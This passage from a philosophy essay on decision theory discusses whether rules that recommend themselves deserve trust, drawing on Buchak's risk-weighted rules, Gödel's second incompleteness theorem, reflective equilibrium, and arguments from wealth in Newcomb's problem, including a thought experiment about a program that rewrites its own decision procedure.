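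But this defence doesn't extend to every rule that fails. The robber responds to the man's state of mind, and the predictor responds to the agent's strategy, so having a certain disposition brings rewards that the acts themselves don't. Nobody responds in this way to the woman who instructs her stockbroker, so a failure in her case is much stronger evidence against a rule than a failure with transparent boxes. If a correct rule has a 0.95 chance of passing and an incorrect one a 0.20 chance, a failure lowers the philosopher's credence that the rule is correct from 0.1 to 0.007. If she thinks predictors and similar cases would give a correct rule only a 0.5 chance of passing, the same failure lowers her credence to 0.065.

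### Fifteen rules that fail

The test is most useful when a rule fails it that its defenders would have expected to pass. In Buchak's theory, an agent who raises her probabilities to a power above 1 is cautious, one who uses a power below 1 seeks risk, and a power of exactly 1 gives expected utility theory. Pettigrew tested the powers from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 2, in steps of 0.1, on the same random choices he used to test Global Dominance. Each of the fifteen rules ranked some other rule above itself.

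He plotted what some of these rules prefer when the agent has credence 0.3 in one of the states.

| Power the agent uses | Powers she ranks above her own |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 0.7 | Between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| 1 (expected utility theory) | None |
| 1.5 | Between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Between 1.2 and 2 |

The two risk-seeking agents would rather use expected utility theory than their own rule. The two cautious agents would prefer a slightly less cautious rule to their own, but they still rank expected utility theory below their own. So an agent's rule can fail the test even if the agent doesn't prefer the rule that passes.

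Suppose a philosopher is sure that one of these sixteen powers is right and gives each a credence of 1/16. If she is also sure that a correct rule never undermines itself, the results make her certain of expected utility theory. If she instead uses pass rates of 0.95 for a correct rule and 0.20 for an incorrect one, and treats the results as independent, a pass multiplies the odds on a rule by 4.75 and a failure divides them by 16. Expected utility theory is the only one of the sixteen to pass, so it gains a factor of 76 on each of its rivals, and she ends with credence 0.84 in it. The test discriminates this well because most of the incorrect rules on her list fail it. Minimizing expected utility would have gained just as much if she had included it.

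Pettigrew hasn't proved that every power other than 1 fails, and he grants that some other way of transforming probabilities might pass. He tried a second family of S-shaped transformations on an agent who doesn't know the price of a bet, and all the ones he plotted failed except the neutral one. Which rule an agent prefers also depends on what she expects. An agent who squares her probabilities can prefer a slightly more cautious power of 2.1 when she expects a bet at an uncertain price and thinks some prices are likelier than others. By contrast, the agent in Pettigrew's University of Oxford lecture who cubes her probabilities approves of her own choices.

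A philosopher can also count the same evidence twice. Pettigrew and colleagues showed that violating Independence leads to failures of self-recommendation. If she finds Independence intuitively compelling, she may already have lowered her credence in Buchak's theory for violating it. The failed test gives her a further reason to accept the principle, but she shouldn't treat the violation and the failure as independent evidence against the theory. Someone who has thought hard about the Allais lotteries and rejected Independence has, in effect, already seen part of the test's result.

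### When passing is a bad sign

If incorrect rules approve of themselves more often than correct ones do, a rule's self-approval is evidence against it. Formal logic has an extreme case. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof, and it is consistent if they can't be used to prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. A theory that contains enough arithmetic can represent proofs as numbers, so it can express the claim that it has no proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if such a theory is consistent and a program can list its axioms, it can't prove this claim. An inconsistent theory can prove it, because every claim follows from a contradiction.

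Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that a theory that does so is inconsistent, provided that three conditions hold:

- A computer program could list the theory's axioms.
- The theory includes enough arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has more than enough.
- The theory expresses its own consistency in the standard way. In particular, its formula for "provable" has to behave like provability: whatever the theory proves, it must also prove to be provable, and it must be able to prove some general facts of this kind about its own proofs.

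The argument uses a sentence G that amounts to "the theory has no proof of G". If the theory proved G, it could also prove that it has a proof of G, which contradicts G. So if the theory is consistent, it has no proof of G. A theory that meets the conditions can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove "if this theory is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and would therefore be inconsistent.

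An inconsistent theory in ordinary logic proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that meets the theorem's conditions can prove that sentence. If a theory that meets them proves its own consistency, any credence that it is consistent should therefore fall to 0. Learning that no such proof exists would raise that credence to 1, but a search cannot establish this. A logician who has checked a million proofs may not have searched far enough, and to prove that no such proof exists, she would have to prove that the theory is consistent.

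Each condition of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters. Dan Willard has constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They escape the theorem because their arithmetic is too weak to prove, for example, that every two numbers have a product. Other exceptions change the meaning of "provable". In J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version, a proof of a sentence counts only if no earlier proof, in a fixed ordering of all proofs, establishes the sentence's denial. Peano arithmetic can show that 0 = 1 isn't provable in this sense by taking a proof that 0 is not 1 and checking that none of the finitely many earlier proofs establishes 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory could pass the same check if its first proof of 0 = 1 came after its first proof that 0 is not 1, so passing is weak evidence of consistency.

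Solomon Feferman found another way around the theorem in 1960. He described the axioms of Peano arithmetic by a procedure that lists them in order and stops before any axiom that would lead to a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the procedure never stops and yields exactly the usual axioms. Peano arithmetic can prove that the axioms described this way are consistent, but the description guarantees this by excluding any axiom that would lead to a contradiction, much as a self-exempting rule excludes itself from its own criticism.

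A consistent theory can even prove that it is inconsistent. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The new theory contains Peano arithmetic, so it also proves its own inconsistency. If the new theory did lead to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove the added axiom false, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that can't happen if Peano arithmetic is consistent. In that case the new theory is also consistent, and the inconsistency it proves is false.

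## Whether reflection improves on a bad starting rule

Someone who still accepts her rule after years of questioning it may deserve more trust than someone who approved of hers at once, depending on how she questioned it and where that questioning could have led.

A simple model treats reflection as a repeated choice of rule. The agent uses her current rule to rank all the rules she can think of. If another rule ranks higher, she adopts it and ranks them all again. She stops when no other rule ranks above her current one. She would therefore have kept the final rule if she had started with it, so judging her reflection requires looking at how she reached that rule.

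### Three patients

The patient in the earlier example has credence 0.4 in Illness 1, and there is an even chance that the pharmacy has only Medicine 2. If she starts with the second-best rule, her strategy is worth 4.2, but her rule recommends the strategy worth 5.7. The square-root rule produces that strategy, because it selects Medicine 1 when both medicines are in stock and Medicine 2 otherwise. If she adopts the square-root rule, she stops there, because it recommends itself.

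| Rule at the start | Expected utility at the start | Rule at the end | Expected utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best | 4.2 | Square-root | 5.7 |
| Minimizing | 3 | Minimizing | 3 |
| Expected utility theory | 6 | Expected utility theory | 6 |

Reflection helped the first patient, but only by luck. If she had thought of just two strategies, her own and refusing all treatment, she would have gone from 4.2 to 3 by following the second-best rule. The second patient can reflect for as long as she likes without changing her mind, and so can an agent with a dogmatic prior or a reader who trusts her horoscope's method to tell her which method to use.

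Risk-sensitive rules are a more encouraging case. In Pettigrew's calculations, an agent who squares her probabilities prefers some less cautious powers, including 1.5, and an agent who uses 1.5 prefers some that are lower still, including 1.1. By small steps she could come close to expected utility theory, which she initially ranked below her own rule. Nobody has proved that she would reach it. And someone who thinks her original caution was rational will say that she has gradually reasoned herself into giving it up.

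Reflection may also go on forever. Suppose an agent chooses between L and R, and the payoff of each option is her prior credence that she would choose the other. If her credence in L is 0.3, L has a payoff of 0.7 and R has a payoff of 0.3, so causal decision theory recommends L. Once she realizes she will choose L, R looks better, and once she realizes she will therefore choose R, L looks better again. She can settle only if she expects to choose each with probability one half.

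### A program that rewrites itself

Writers on artificial intelligence have asked what a program that follows causal decision theory would do if it could change its own code. The answer is clear in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor that is 99% accurate decides whether to put a million dollars in a closed box.

Suppose the program can rewrite itself on Monday and will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor will read its code on Tuesday. The other read it on Sunday and has already filled the boxes. Let p be the program's credence that Sunday's predictor put the million in. Causal decision theory values the possible choices like this:

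| Successor's choice on Friday | Boxes filled after Tuesday's reading | Boxes filled after Sunday's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | p × $1 million |
| Take both | $11,000 | p × $1 million + $1,000 |

A program that rewrites itself on Monday can affect what Tuesday's predictor finds, but not what Sunday's predictor found. It therefore adopts a successor that takes one box when facing Tuesday's predictor and both boxes when facing Sunday's.

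The rewrite must change both what the successor chooses on Friday and how it judges further rewrites. If it still judged them by causal decision theory, then on Wednesday, with both sets of boxes full, it would change back to taking both boxes every time. Tuesday's predictor would foresee this and leave the closed box empty. Because the successor judges rewrites differently from its predecessor, it does not rewrite itself again.

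Suppose an identical program gets its first chance to rewrite itself on Wednesday. Both predictions have already been made, so it takes both boxes in both problems. If the predictors are right about each program 99% of the time, it averages $22,000 in total, against $1,001,000 for the program that rewrote itself on Monday. A program that started with evidential decision theory would average $1,980,000, because it would count its own one-boxing as evidence about Sunday's prediction too and take one box both times. The rule a program ends up with therefore depends on the theory it started with, and even on the day it began to reflect.

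Dates are only a rough guide to what the successor will do. A program can make a later copy of itself cooperate by becoming a cooperator first, because the copy inherits the new code. But a person who changes her own rule doesn't change how her friends vote, whenever they came to think like her, so causal decision theory gives her no reason to coordinate with them. Some writers therefore seem wrong to suggest that a person who made such a change at twenty would later vote in step with friends whose thinking had converged with hers the summer after, but not with friends who came to resemble her in childhood.

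Some losses therefore remain however much the program rewrites itself. For example, a blackmailer might copy the program's code on Sunday and threaten only programs he expects to pay. A threatened program loses 2 if it pays and 3 if it refuses. By Monday, becoming a program that refuses would not change his prediction, so according to causal decision theory the program would gain nothing by it. A program whose code had always shown that it would refuse would never have been threatened.

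Critics of causal decision theory count all this against it. They say the theory's main attraction is that its followers always take a guaranteed $1,000. The successor gives up that money whenever the prediction came after the rewrite, so the critics see no reason to insist on taking it in the other cases. They would rather start with a theory that treats all predictions alike and doesn't need rewriting.

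Defenders can reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem itself, that the theory is about which choices are rational, not which program to install. A utilitarian can similarly advise people against calculating utilities. The critics' preferred theories have a drawback too, since like Meacham's rule they can pass up money that the agent can see. Perhaps no theory has every property people want, just as no voting rule does. For program designers, the dispute may matter less than it seems, since both sides would build a program that takes one box if the prediction has not yet been made.

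The successor's stability is of little use to either critics or defenders of causal decision theory, because that theory was used to choose the successor. A critic who distrusts the theory has no reason to trust the choice, and a defender who already accepts the theory doesn't need the extra support.

### Beliefs that discredit themselves

People can also reflect on how they came by their beliefs. Some writers on artificial agents call a set of beliefs self-ratifying if it implies that the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson gives an example of beliefs that fail this test. Oscar, the more optimistic of two brothers, comes to believe that they differ only because he happened to inherit a gene that his brother didn't. If he is right, his optimism has nothing to do with how things are likely to turn out, and by his own account he shouldn't rely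 on it.

This kind of failure shows that Oscar can't hold both his optimism and his explanation of it with full confidence, whichever is false. It is most informative when the theory makes a definite claim about the people who believe it. A psychologist who holds that people only respond to stimuli, and can't reason about the world, seems to imply that she couldn't have reasoned her way to her theory. But she can reply that she wrote her book by responding to one stimulus after another, and that good books are written this way. Her critics will find this reply absurd, but it answers them by her own standards.

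A set of beliefs can easily endorse itself. If someone believes that God gave her all her beliefs, including this one, her beliefs endorse themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, gives a cruder example in the 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He describes a sheet of paper stating that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Believing the sheet is not a way to learn the mass of helium, because people have to observe the universe to learn about it.

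### Gamblers who have thought it over

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a well-known version of the reflective process, in which people justify their rules of inference by adjusting both the rules and the particular inferences they accept until the two agree. John Rawls later named this agreement reflective equilibrium. Goodman thought this agreement was all the justification a rule needed, for induction as well as deduction.

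Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, replied that plainly bad rules can be in equilibrium too. Many gamblers think that the longer a number has failed to come up in a fair game, the likelier it is to come up next. They bet accordingly, and there is little reason to think they would reject the principle if someone stated it to them. Henry Coppée endorsed it in the 1874 edition of a logic textbook he had first published while a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania.

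Other errors look just as comfortable. Psychologists gave people figures like these for a medical treatment:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

Although 87.5% of patients recovered in each group, many people concluded that the treatment worked, citing the 581 cures. Those who made this mistake were also willing to endorse the rule behind it, that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

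A follower of Goodman can object that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that a gambler will often give up the fallacy under questioning. They ask him whether past throws causally affect later ones. When he says no, they ask how a number's long absence could raise its chances, and he usually has no answer.

Questioning can also make people doubt a correct view. Stich and Nisbett did this to a few people by arguing that a fair coin must come up heads about half the time in the long run, so a long run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If ten heads are followed by 990 ordinary tosses, we should expect 505 heads in the thousand, or 50.5%. The share of heads gets close to half without any extra tails. A student with no training in statistics may not see this, especially if a professor makes the argument.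 So longer and stricter reflection may have no single end point, even for one person.

Goodman's follower could insist that the fallacy is justified for gamblers who reach equilibrium with it. Stich and Nisbett find that bizarre, and accepting it would make equilibrium worthless as evidence that a rule will win money. Appealing to the equilibrium of experts instead handles their examples well, but they reject it as an analysis of what "justified" means, because someone who thinks all the experts are wrong isn't contradicting himself. On their final account, a speaker who calls a rule justified means that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. There may then be no rational way to settle disputes about whom to consult.

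Consulting experts is sound practical advice when the experts have been tested. Coppée was an expert by the usual social signs. Stich went further in a later paper, *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, and argued that reflective equilibrium can't settle which of several ways of thinking people should use.

### Caligula and future Tuesdays

Rolling the dice can show that the gambler's predictions are wrong, but it is less clear what could show that someone's values are wrong. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, imagined a Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as he can and whose values are perfectly coherent. Like the patient who minimizes expected utility, he can examine his aim thoroughly and find nothing wrong with it.

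Sharon Street accepts that reflection may not correct a bad starting rule. On her theory, things are valuable because people value them, and a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values and the facts. She can be wrong about her reasons if she is misinformed or if one of her values conflicts with the rest, but no outside standard applies. Greif (2025) points out in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that a coherent and well-informed Caligula would then have most reason to torture. Kantian philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard disagree, because they think certain moral conclusions follow from anyone's standpoint. If they are right, Caligula has made a mistake somewhere and full reflection would expose it.

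Street has also defended a stranger character, invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about pain in the usual way except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply by the philosopher Richard Chappell, Street distinguishes two ways to understand the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets having arranged an agonizing operation for Tuesday. This man has no stable rule for the whole week, so he is a worse example of coherence than a man who stayed indifferent all through Tuesday would be.

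On Street's view, a value is correct because it survives scrutiny by a person's other values, so stability is part of what makes the value correct rather than evidence that it is. This doesn't hold for beliefs about dice, which can survive scrutiny by a person's other beliefs and still be false. Someone who thinks that Caligula is wrong, however coherent he is, should treat values more like beliefs about dice and conclude that coherence proves little.

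Even on Street's terms, the result of reflection can depend on which value a person starts from. Greif describes a man who values both smoking and long-term health. If he starts from health, he concludes that he should stop smoking, and if he starts from smoking, he concludes that he needn't live so long. Street would have him start from the value he holds most strongly. Greif objects that she can't derive this requirement from what it is to value something, since a man who starts from the weaker value is still valuing, even if he does it badly.

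A mistake made during reflection can also change where it leads. In another of Greif's examples, a person starts with five values that, properly worked out, support three of the five and two new ones. But she mistakenly discards two of the three she should have kept and adopts a new one. Her altered values now support a set of four, none of which were among the five supported before. Even if she reflects flawlessly from there, she may find no sign of the mistake in her new outlook.

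### Using the mind one has

None of this lets anyone avoid reflecting with her own judgment, and Yudkowsky argues in his essay that nothing can. Someone who decides to trust a computer program instead of her brain has used her brain to decide that. In his view, she should examine all her principles, including those she uses to do the examining, replace any that fail, and then repeat the process with the improved set. One result, which he states in *My Kind of Reflection*, is that people may use induction to judge whether induction will keep working.

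Yudkowsky recognizes that reflection may not correct a bad starting rule. Counterinductive minds, which expect past patterns to reverse, could cite their method's past failures as evidence that it will work next time. He asks whether most randomly generated minds would end up wrong after settling into coherence, and answers that human minds are not random. Natural selection would have eliminated brains that learned backwards, so people have some reason to think they started with tolerable rules.

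This won't persuade the woman at the urn, and it supports some judgments much better than others. Yudkowsky himself notes that evolution fitted the brain for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, and choosing between decision theories surely has less to do with that life than spotting a lion does. Still, it is the right kind of answer, because it gives a reason to trust the starting point other than the starting point's approval of itself.

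He writes, "The point is not to be reflectively consistent. The point is to win." Someone who examines herself in order to win will become more consistent, but the case of the minimizing patient shows that becoming more consistent doesn't necessarily help someone win.

His best example of successful reflection is a believer who loses her faith. She assesses her religion while she still believes it, rather than clearing her mind of it first. She notices that her prayers go unanswered, or that the God who speaks in her heart can't tell her the hundredth digit of pi. Dealing with other people has already taught her standards for reliable informants, and her religion doesn't meet them.

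### When the outcome is worth something

Unlike Caligula's, the other judgments of the believer and the questioned gambler came partly from sources other than the rule being tested. The gambler learned about causes by handling objects, not by betting, so his view that past rolls don't affect the next one could count against his betting rule. Street's simplest example, an organism whose only value is its own death, is at the opposite extreme. It has nothing to check that value against, so on her theory the value is neither correct nor incorrect.

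Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much the other judgments can add. Suppose a person has eleven judgments that bear on whether to keep a rule, and goes with the majority.

| Each judgment's chance of being right | How the judgments are related | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independent | 92% |
| 70% | All from one source | 70% |
| 40% | Independent | 25% |

If the judgments are equally likely to be independent or to all come from one source, the figure for the 70% case is about 81%, so partial independence still helps. In the last row, where the judgments are worse than a coin toss, consulting more of them makes the person more likely to be wrong. Long reflection can therefore make a bad start worse, although it improves on a good enough one.

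She must also be willing to give up the rule. Eleven good judgments don't help someone who would have kept her rule whatever they were, like the horoscope reader or anyone whose rule exempts itself. Some of Stich and Nisbett's gamblers gave up their principle when questioned, which shows that the questions could change a person's mind. Someone who kept her principle after the same questions, and could answer them, would therefore have better support for it than someone who had never heard them.

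Because the result in Greif's examples depends on the route taken, she can also check her rule by starting again with her judgments in a different order, or by comparing notes with people who began with different rules. The two programs that rewrote themselves on different days fail this check, since they never reach the same answer about Tuesday's boxes. Agreement would be some evidence in a rule's favour, as long as the people who agree didn't learn the same mistake from the same source. Stich and Nisbett stopped short of converting anyone to the gambler's fallacy, for what they call obvious moral reasons, but if they had converted a whole class, the students could have compared notes and found that they all agreed on the same mistake.

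## Measuring performance without assuming one of the rules

Those students would learn more from recording how often overdue numbers came up than from finding that they all agreed. The record would be the same whatever they thought of the gambler's fallacy. If we could score decision rules in a similar way, we wouldn't need to apply each rule to itself. But anyone who wants to keep such a score has to settle four things:

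- what counts as doing well
- which situations to include
- how much weight to give each situation
- what would have happened if the agent had used a different rule

The rules under comparison can disagree about any of these, so an apparently neutral score may already favour one of them.

### What a score has to settle

*Self-recommending decision theories* includes an example in which the result depends on what counts as doing well. An agent is equally likely to face either of two choices, and in each choice two states are equally likely. One choice is between an option that yields 3 or 6 and one that yields 2 or 8. The other is between an option that yields 4 or 19 and one that yields 7 or 9. The agent follows Buchak's rule and squares her probabilities, so she would pick the first option in both.

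| | Results, each with probability 1/4 | Average | Worst | Value by her own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her rule's picks | 3, 4, 6, 19 | 8 | 3 | 4.875 |
| The opposite picks | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 6.5 | 2 | 5.125 |

Her picks do better on average and in the worst case, but worse by her own measure. The only dispute is over how to combine the eight results.

Pettigrew shows that any rule that disagrees with expected utility theory does worse on average over all the decision problems an agent might face. He doesn't count this as a neutral argument for the theory, because that average is just the expected utility for someone who thinks each problem equally likely. Comparing rules by their averages therefore assumes the theory being tested, even though averaging seems like the natural way to combine a rule's results across problems.

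Even if everyone accepts averaging, which rule does better also depends on how much weight each kind of choice gets. Suppose people sometimes choose between a sure 1 and a coin toss for 3 or nothing, and sometimes between a sure 1 and a coin toss for 1.5 or nothing. Maximin always takes the sure 1, while Maximax always takes the coin toss, which is worth 1.5 on average in the first kind of choice and 0.75 in the second. Maximax therefore has the higher average if more than a third of the choices are of the first kind, and Maximin does if less than a third are.

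A score must also leave out options that nobody has. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes a "Floating Decision Theory" that recommends floating gently to the ground to someone falling from the Empire State Building. Floating is better than falling, so this theory would score higher than other theories on any measure that counted floating as an option. A similar question about what counts as an option comes up in Newcomb's problem, where it's unclear whether a person already standing in front of the boxes can still choose to be someone whom the predictor would have rewarded.

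### Losing for certain

Exploitability arguments avoid averages because they rest on choices in which a rule does worse than an alternative in every state. In the two bets on rain, for example, a follower of Maximin takes 1 unit for sure each time, although one gamble pays 3 if it rains and the other pays 3 if it stays dry. Taking both gambles would leave the follower with more in total, whether or not it rains.

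| | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Sure unit twice | 2 | 2 |
| Only the gamble on rain | 4 | 1 |
| Only the gamble on dry weather | 1 | 4 |
| Both gambles | 3 | 3 |

This comparison doesn't assume that Maximin is wrong. It uses no probabilities or weights, and everyone agrees that her choices don't affect the weather. Maximin itself ranks taking both gambles first if we apply it to the whole table, because that option's worst case, 3, is the best available.

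That also lets her avoid the loss if she knows that both offers are coming and judges each choice by her final total. Once she has taken the gamble on rain, adding the other gamble guarantees her 3, while adding the sure unit would leave her with only 1 in dry weather. She can foresee that she will take the second gamble, so she takes the first. She loses only if the second offer surprises her or if she treats each offer as if it were the only one.

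The square-root rule has the same weakness. At even odds, it values each gamble at about 0.87 and the sure unit at 1, so someone who applies it to one offer at a time also ends up with 2. An expected utility maximizer avoids this without any warning. If her credences stay the same and her utilities add across offers, taking the best option each time gives her the highest possible expected total, so no other combination of choices can be better in every state.

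In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) describes the same way out for people whose preferences go in a circle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might start with A and pay a merchant 10 cents to swap it for C, another 10 to swap C for B, and another 10 to get A back. She then has what she started with, minus 30 cents. If she knows the merchant's plan, she can refuse the first swap. Arntzenius grants that this response is coherent but still finds such preferences deeply worrying.

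So exploitability arguments are more neutral than averages, but they count only against agents who don't see the later offers coming.

### Why one-boxers are richer

In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose 100 people take only the closed box, 100 others take both, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
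|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They argue that one-boxers will foreseeably do far better on average, so causal decision theory seems to recommend the option that does worse.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz instead compares people who had the same choice. Nearly all the one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and nearly all the two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. In each group, those who took both boxes always got $1,000 more. Schwarz compares the one-boxers' argument to advice to fly first class because first-class passengers tend to be rich.

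Defenders of evidential decision theory could say that what matters is the return an agent can expect, given her evidence and her act. But that is how their theory defines expected utility, so the argument would assume the theory.

Some causal decision theorists are also uneasy about the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, says he accepted this reply from 1976 but came to find it "self-pitying" and wrong. He now thinks a causal decision theorist should take one box. He argues that her decision comes before the prediction and causes both the prediction and the act, so deciding to take one box helps to fill it. He admits that it sounds strange for someone to have decided before she has heard of the boxes, but answers that people also have beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. If he is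 right, the columns no longer compare people in the same situation, because the contents of the box depend on the decision.

### Ten games of baseball

Arntzenius answered the argument from wealth with a case in which evidential decision theorists seem to end up poorer. Mary has to bet on every game between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it.

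If Mary hears that she will win, she gains $2 by betting on the Red Sox and only $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she loses $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. As an evidential decision theorist, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argues that because her bet has no effect on who wins, a causal decision theorist would always bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents a game. The table gives the expected results over ten games.

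| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 9 games, gains $1 each | 1 game, loses $2 | +$7 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 1 game, gains $2 | 9 games, loses $1 each | −$7 |

This table reverses the pattern in the table for Newcomb's problem. The causal decision theorist has the better total, while the evidential decision theorist does better in each column. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts and that his example is subtly incoherent. An evidential decision theorist can consistently compare people who have the same information when they choose, which means comparing rows in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are hidden, and columns in the baseball case, where Mary has heard the prediction. A causal decision theorist can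 just as consistently hold fixed whatever the agent can't affect, which is the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem and the winner of the game in the baseball case.

The causal decision theorist's $7 also depends on her having no opinion about how she will bet. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that if she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should conclude that the Yankees will lose. Causal decision theory then favours the Red Sox. But if she expects to bet on the Red Sox and hears the same thing, it favours the Yankees, so she may go back and forth like the man in the desert.

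### Giving everyone the same opportunities

Wells thinks wealth is evidence of good choices only if people had equal opportunities. He imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer fills the closed box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers get rich, but nobody would conclude that they chose well. According to Wells, the same is true in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on a brain scan that detects some property most one-boxers have.

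He then describes a case in which a fair coin decides what everyone finds. A box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take it for free, which brings an average gain of $1,000, or pay $3,000 for it, which brings an average loss of $2,000. Paying seems pointless, but there is also a light, and a predictor set it after the coin toss:

- If the box held the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, the light is on.
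- If the box held the invoice and the predictor expected her to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tossed another coin to set the light.

Suppose the predictor is always right. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it holds the cheque. Under evidential decision theory, paying is then worth $3,000 and taking the box for free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign that it holds the invoice, so that option is worth −$4,000 and paying is worth about −$3,667. An evidential decision theorist who can see whether the light is on will therefore pay for the box in either case.

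She can foresee this, and before she looks, she would rather take the box for free. If she can pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, she does, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells concludes that evidential decision theory is wrong.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed argues that Wells's story could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal decision theorists in each. He also offers a case in which causal decision theorists have the same opportunities but end up poorer. Part of his objection to Wells is that her two agents don't start in the same position, since each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that this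 objection would also undermine the argument from wealth in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one.

Weatherson gives his own example in which both agents have the same beliefs when they make different choices. An agent sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon that has already predicted her strategy hears her answer and guesses how the coin landed. If her answer gives it no information, it guesses at random. Her payoffs are as follows.

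| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "Up". After tails, an evidential decision theorist says "Down" because she expects 44 from it and only 34 from "Up". But her strategy lets the demon work out how the coin landed, so she never gets the 400, and she averages 42. An agent who follows J. Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "Up" however the coin lands. The demon then has to guess, and she averages 127.

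Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. If we lower the 400 to any amount between 0 and 60, the evidential decision theorist has the higher average, although neither agent's choices change. The two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, and the payoff we lowered is available only after heads. So which theory makes its followers richer can depend on an amount that is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about.

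In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow suggests that the sign of rationality is creating wealth over the long run rather than having it. This fits the idea that nobody deserves credit for finding a full box. But measuring how much wealth a choice created requires saying what would have happened otherwise, so this measure won't settle the original dispute.

### Fair problems

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) extends the argument from wealth in a way that counts against evidential decision theory. Its followers' success doesn't carry over to the transparent boxes, where they take both and usually leave with $1,000. If getting rich is what counts, a theory whose followers get rich in both cases should be better. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, is meant to be such a theory. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were determining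 the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, including in a predictor's model of her, so she takes only the first box even when she can see into both.

No decision theory can do best in every situation, because someone could always fine people for following it. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. To exclude such cases, defenders of functional decision theory count only fair problems, in which an agent's results depend on what she does or would do, not on the theory that leads her to do it. The dinner is unfair by this definition, but Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, whatever their reason.

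This definition excludes some rigged cases, but it leaves open whom to compare. Suppose a perfect predictor offers the boxes to every two-boxer but to only 1 in 10,000 one-boxers. Results still depend only on what people would do. Among those offered the boxes, one-boxers receive $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000. Averaged over everyone, though, one-boxers get $100 and two-boxers still get $1,000. We have to choose one of these populations before fairness can help us judge which rule performs better.

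Schwarz has a similar objection about the transparent boxes. If one person sees a million dollars in the first box and another sees that it is empty, he thinks they face different choices, so it doesn't matter which of them leaves richer. Functional decision theory treats their situations as the same. Schwarz admits that he can't defend his way of sorting cases without begging the question, but he thinks nobody else can defend theirs without doing so either. He concludes that in debates between decision rules, arguments from wealth "always beg the question". His review *On Functional Decision Theory* presents it as standard lore that people are sometimes better off being irrational, as the man facing the robber was.

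The philosopher William MacAskill objects that defenders of functional decision theory often ask which decision procedure is best to have. Causal decision theorists already treat that as a separate question from which acts are rational, so comparing procedures doesn't show that causal decision theory is wrong about acts.

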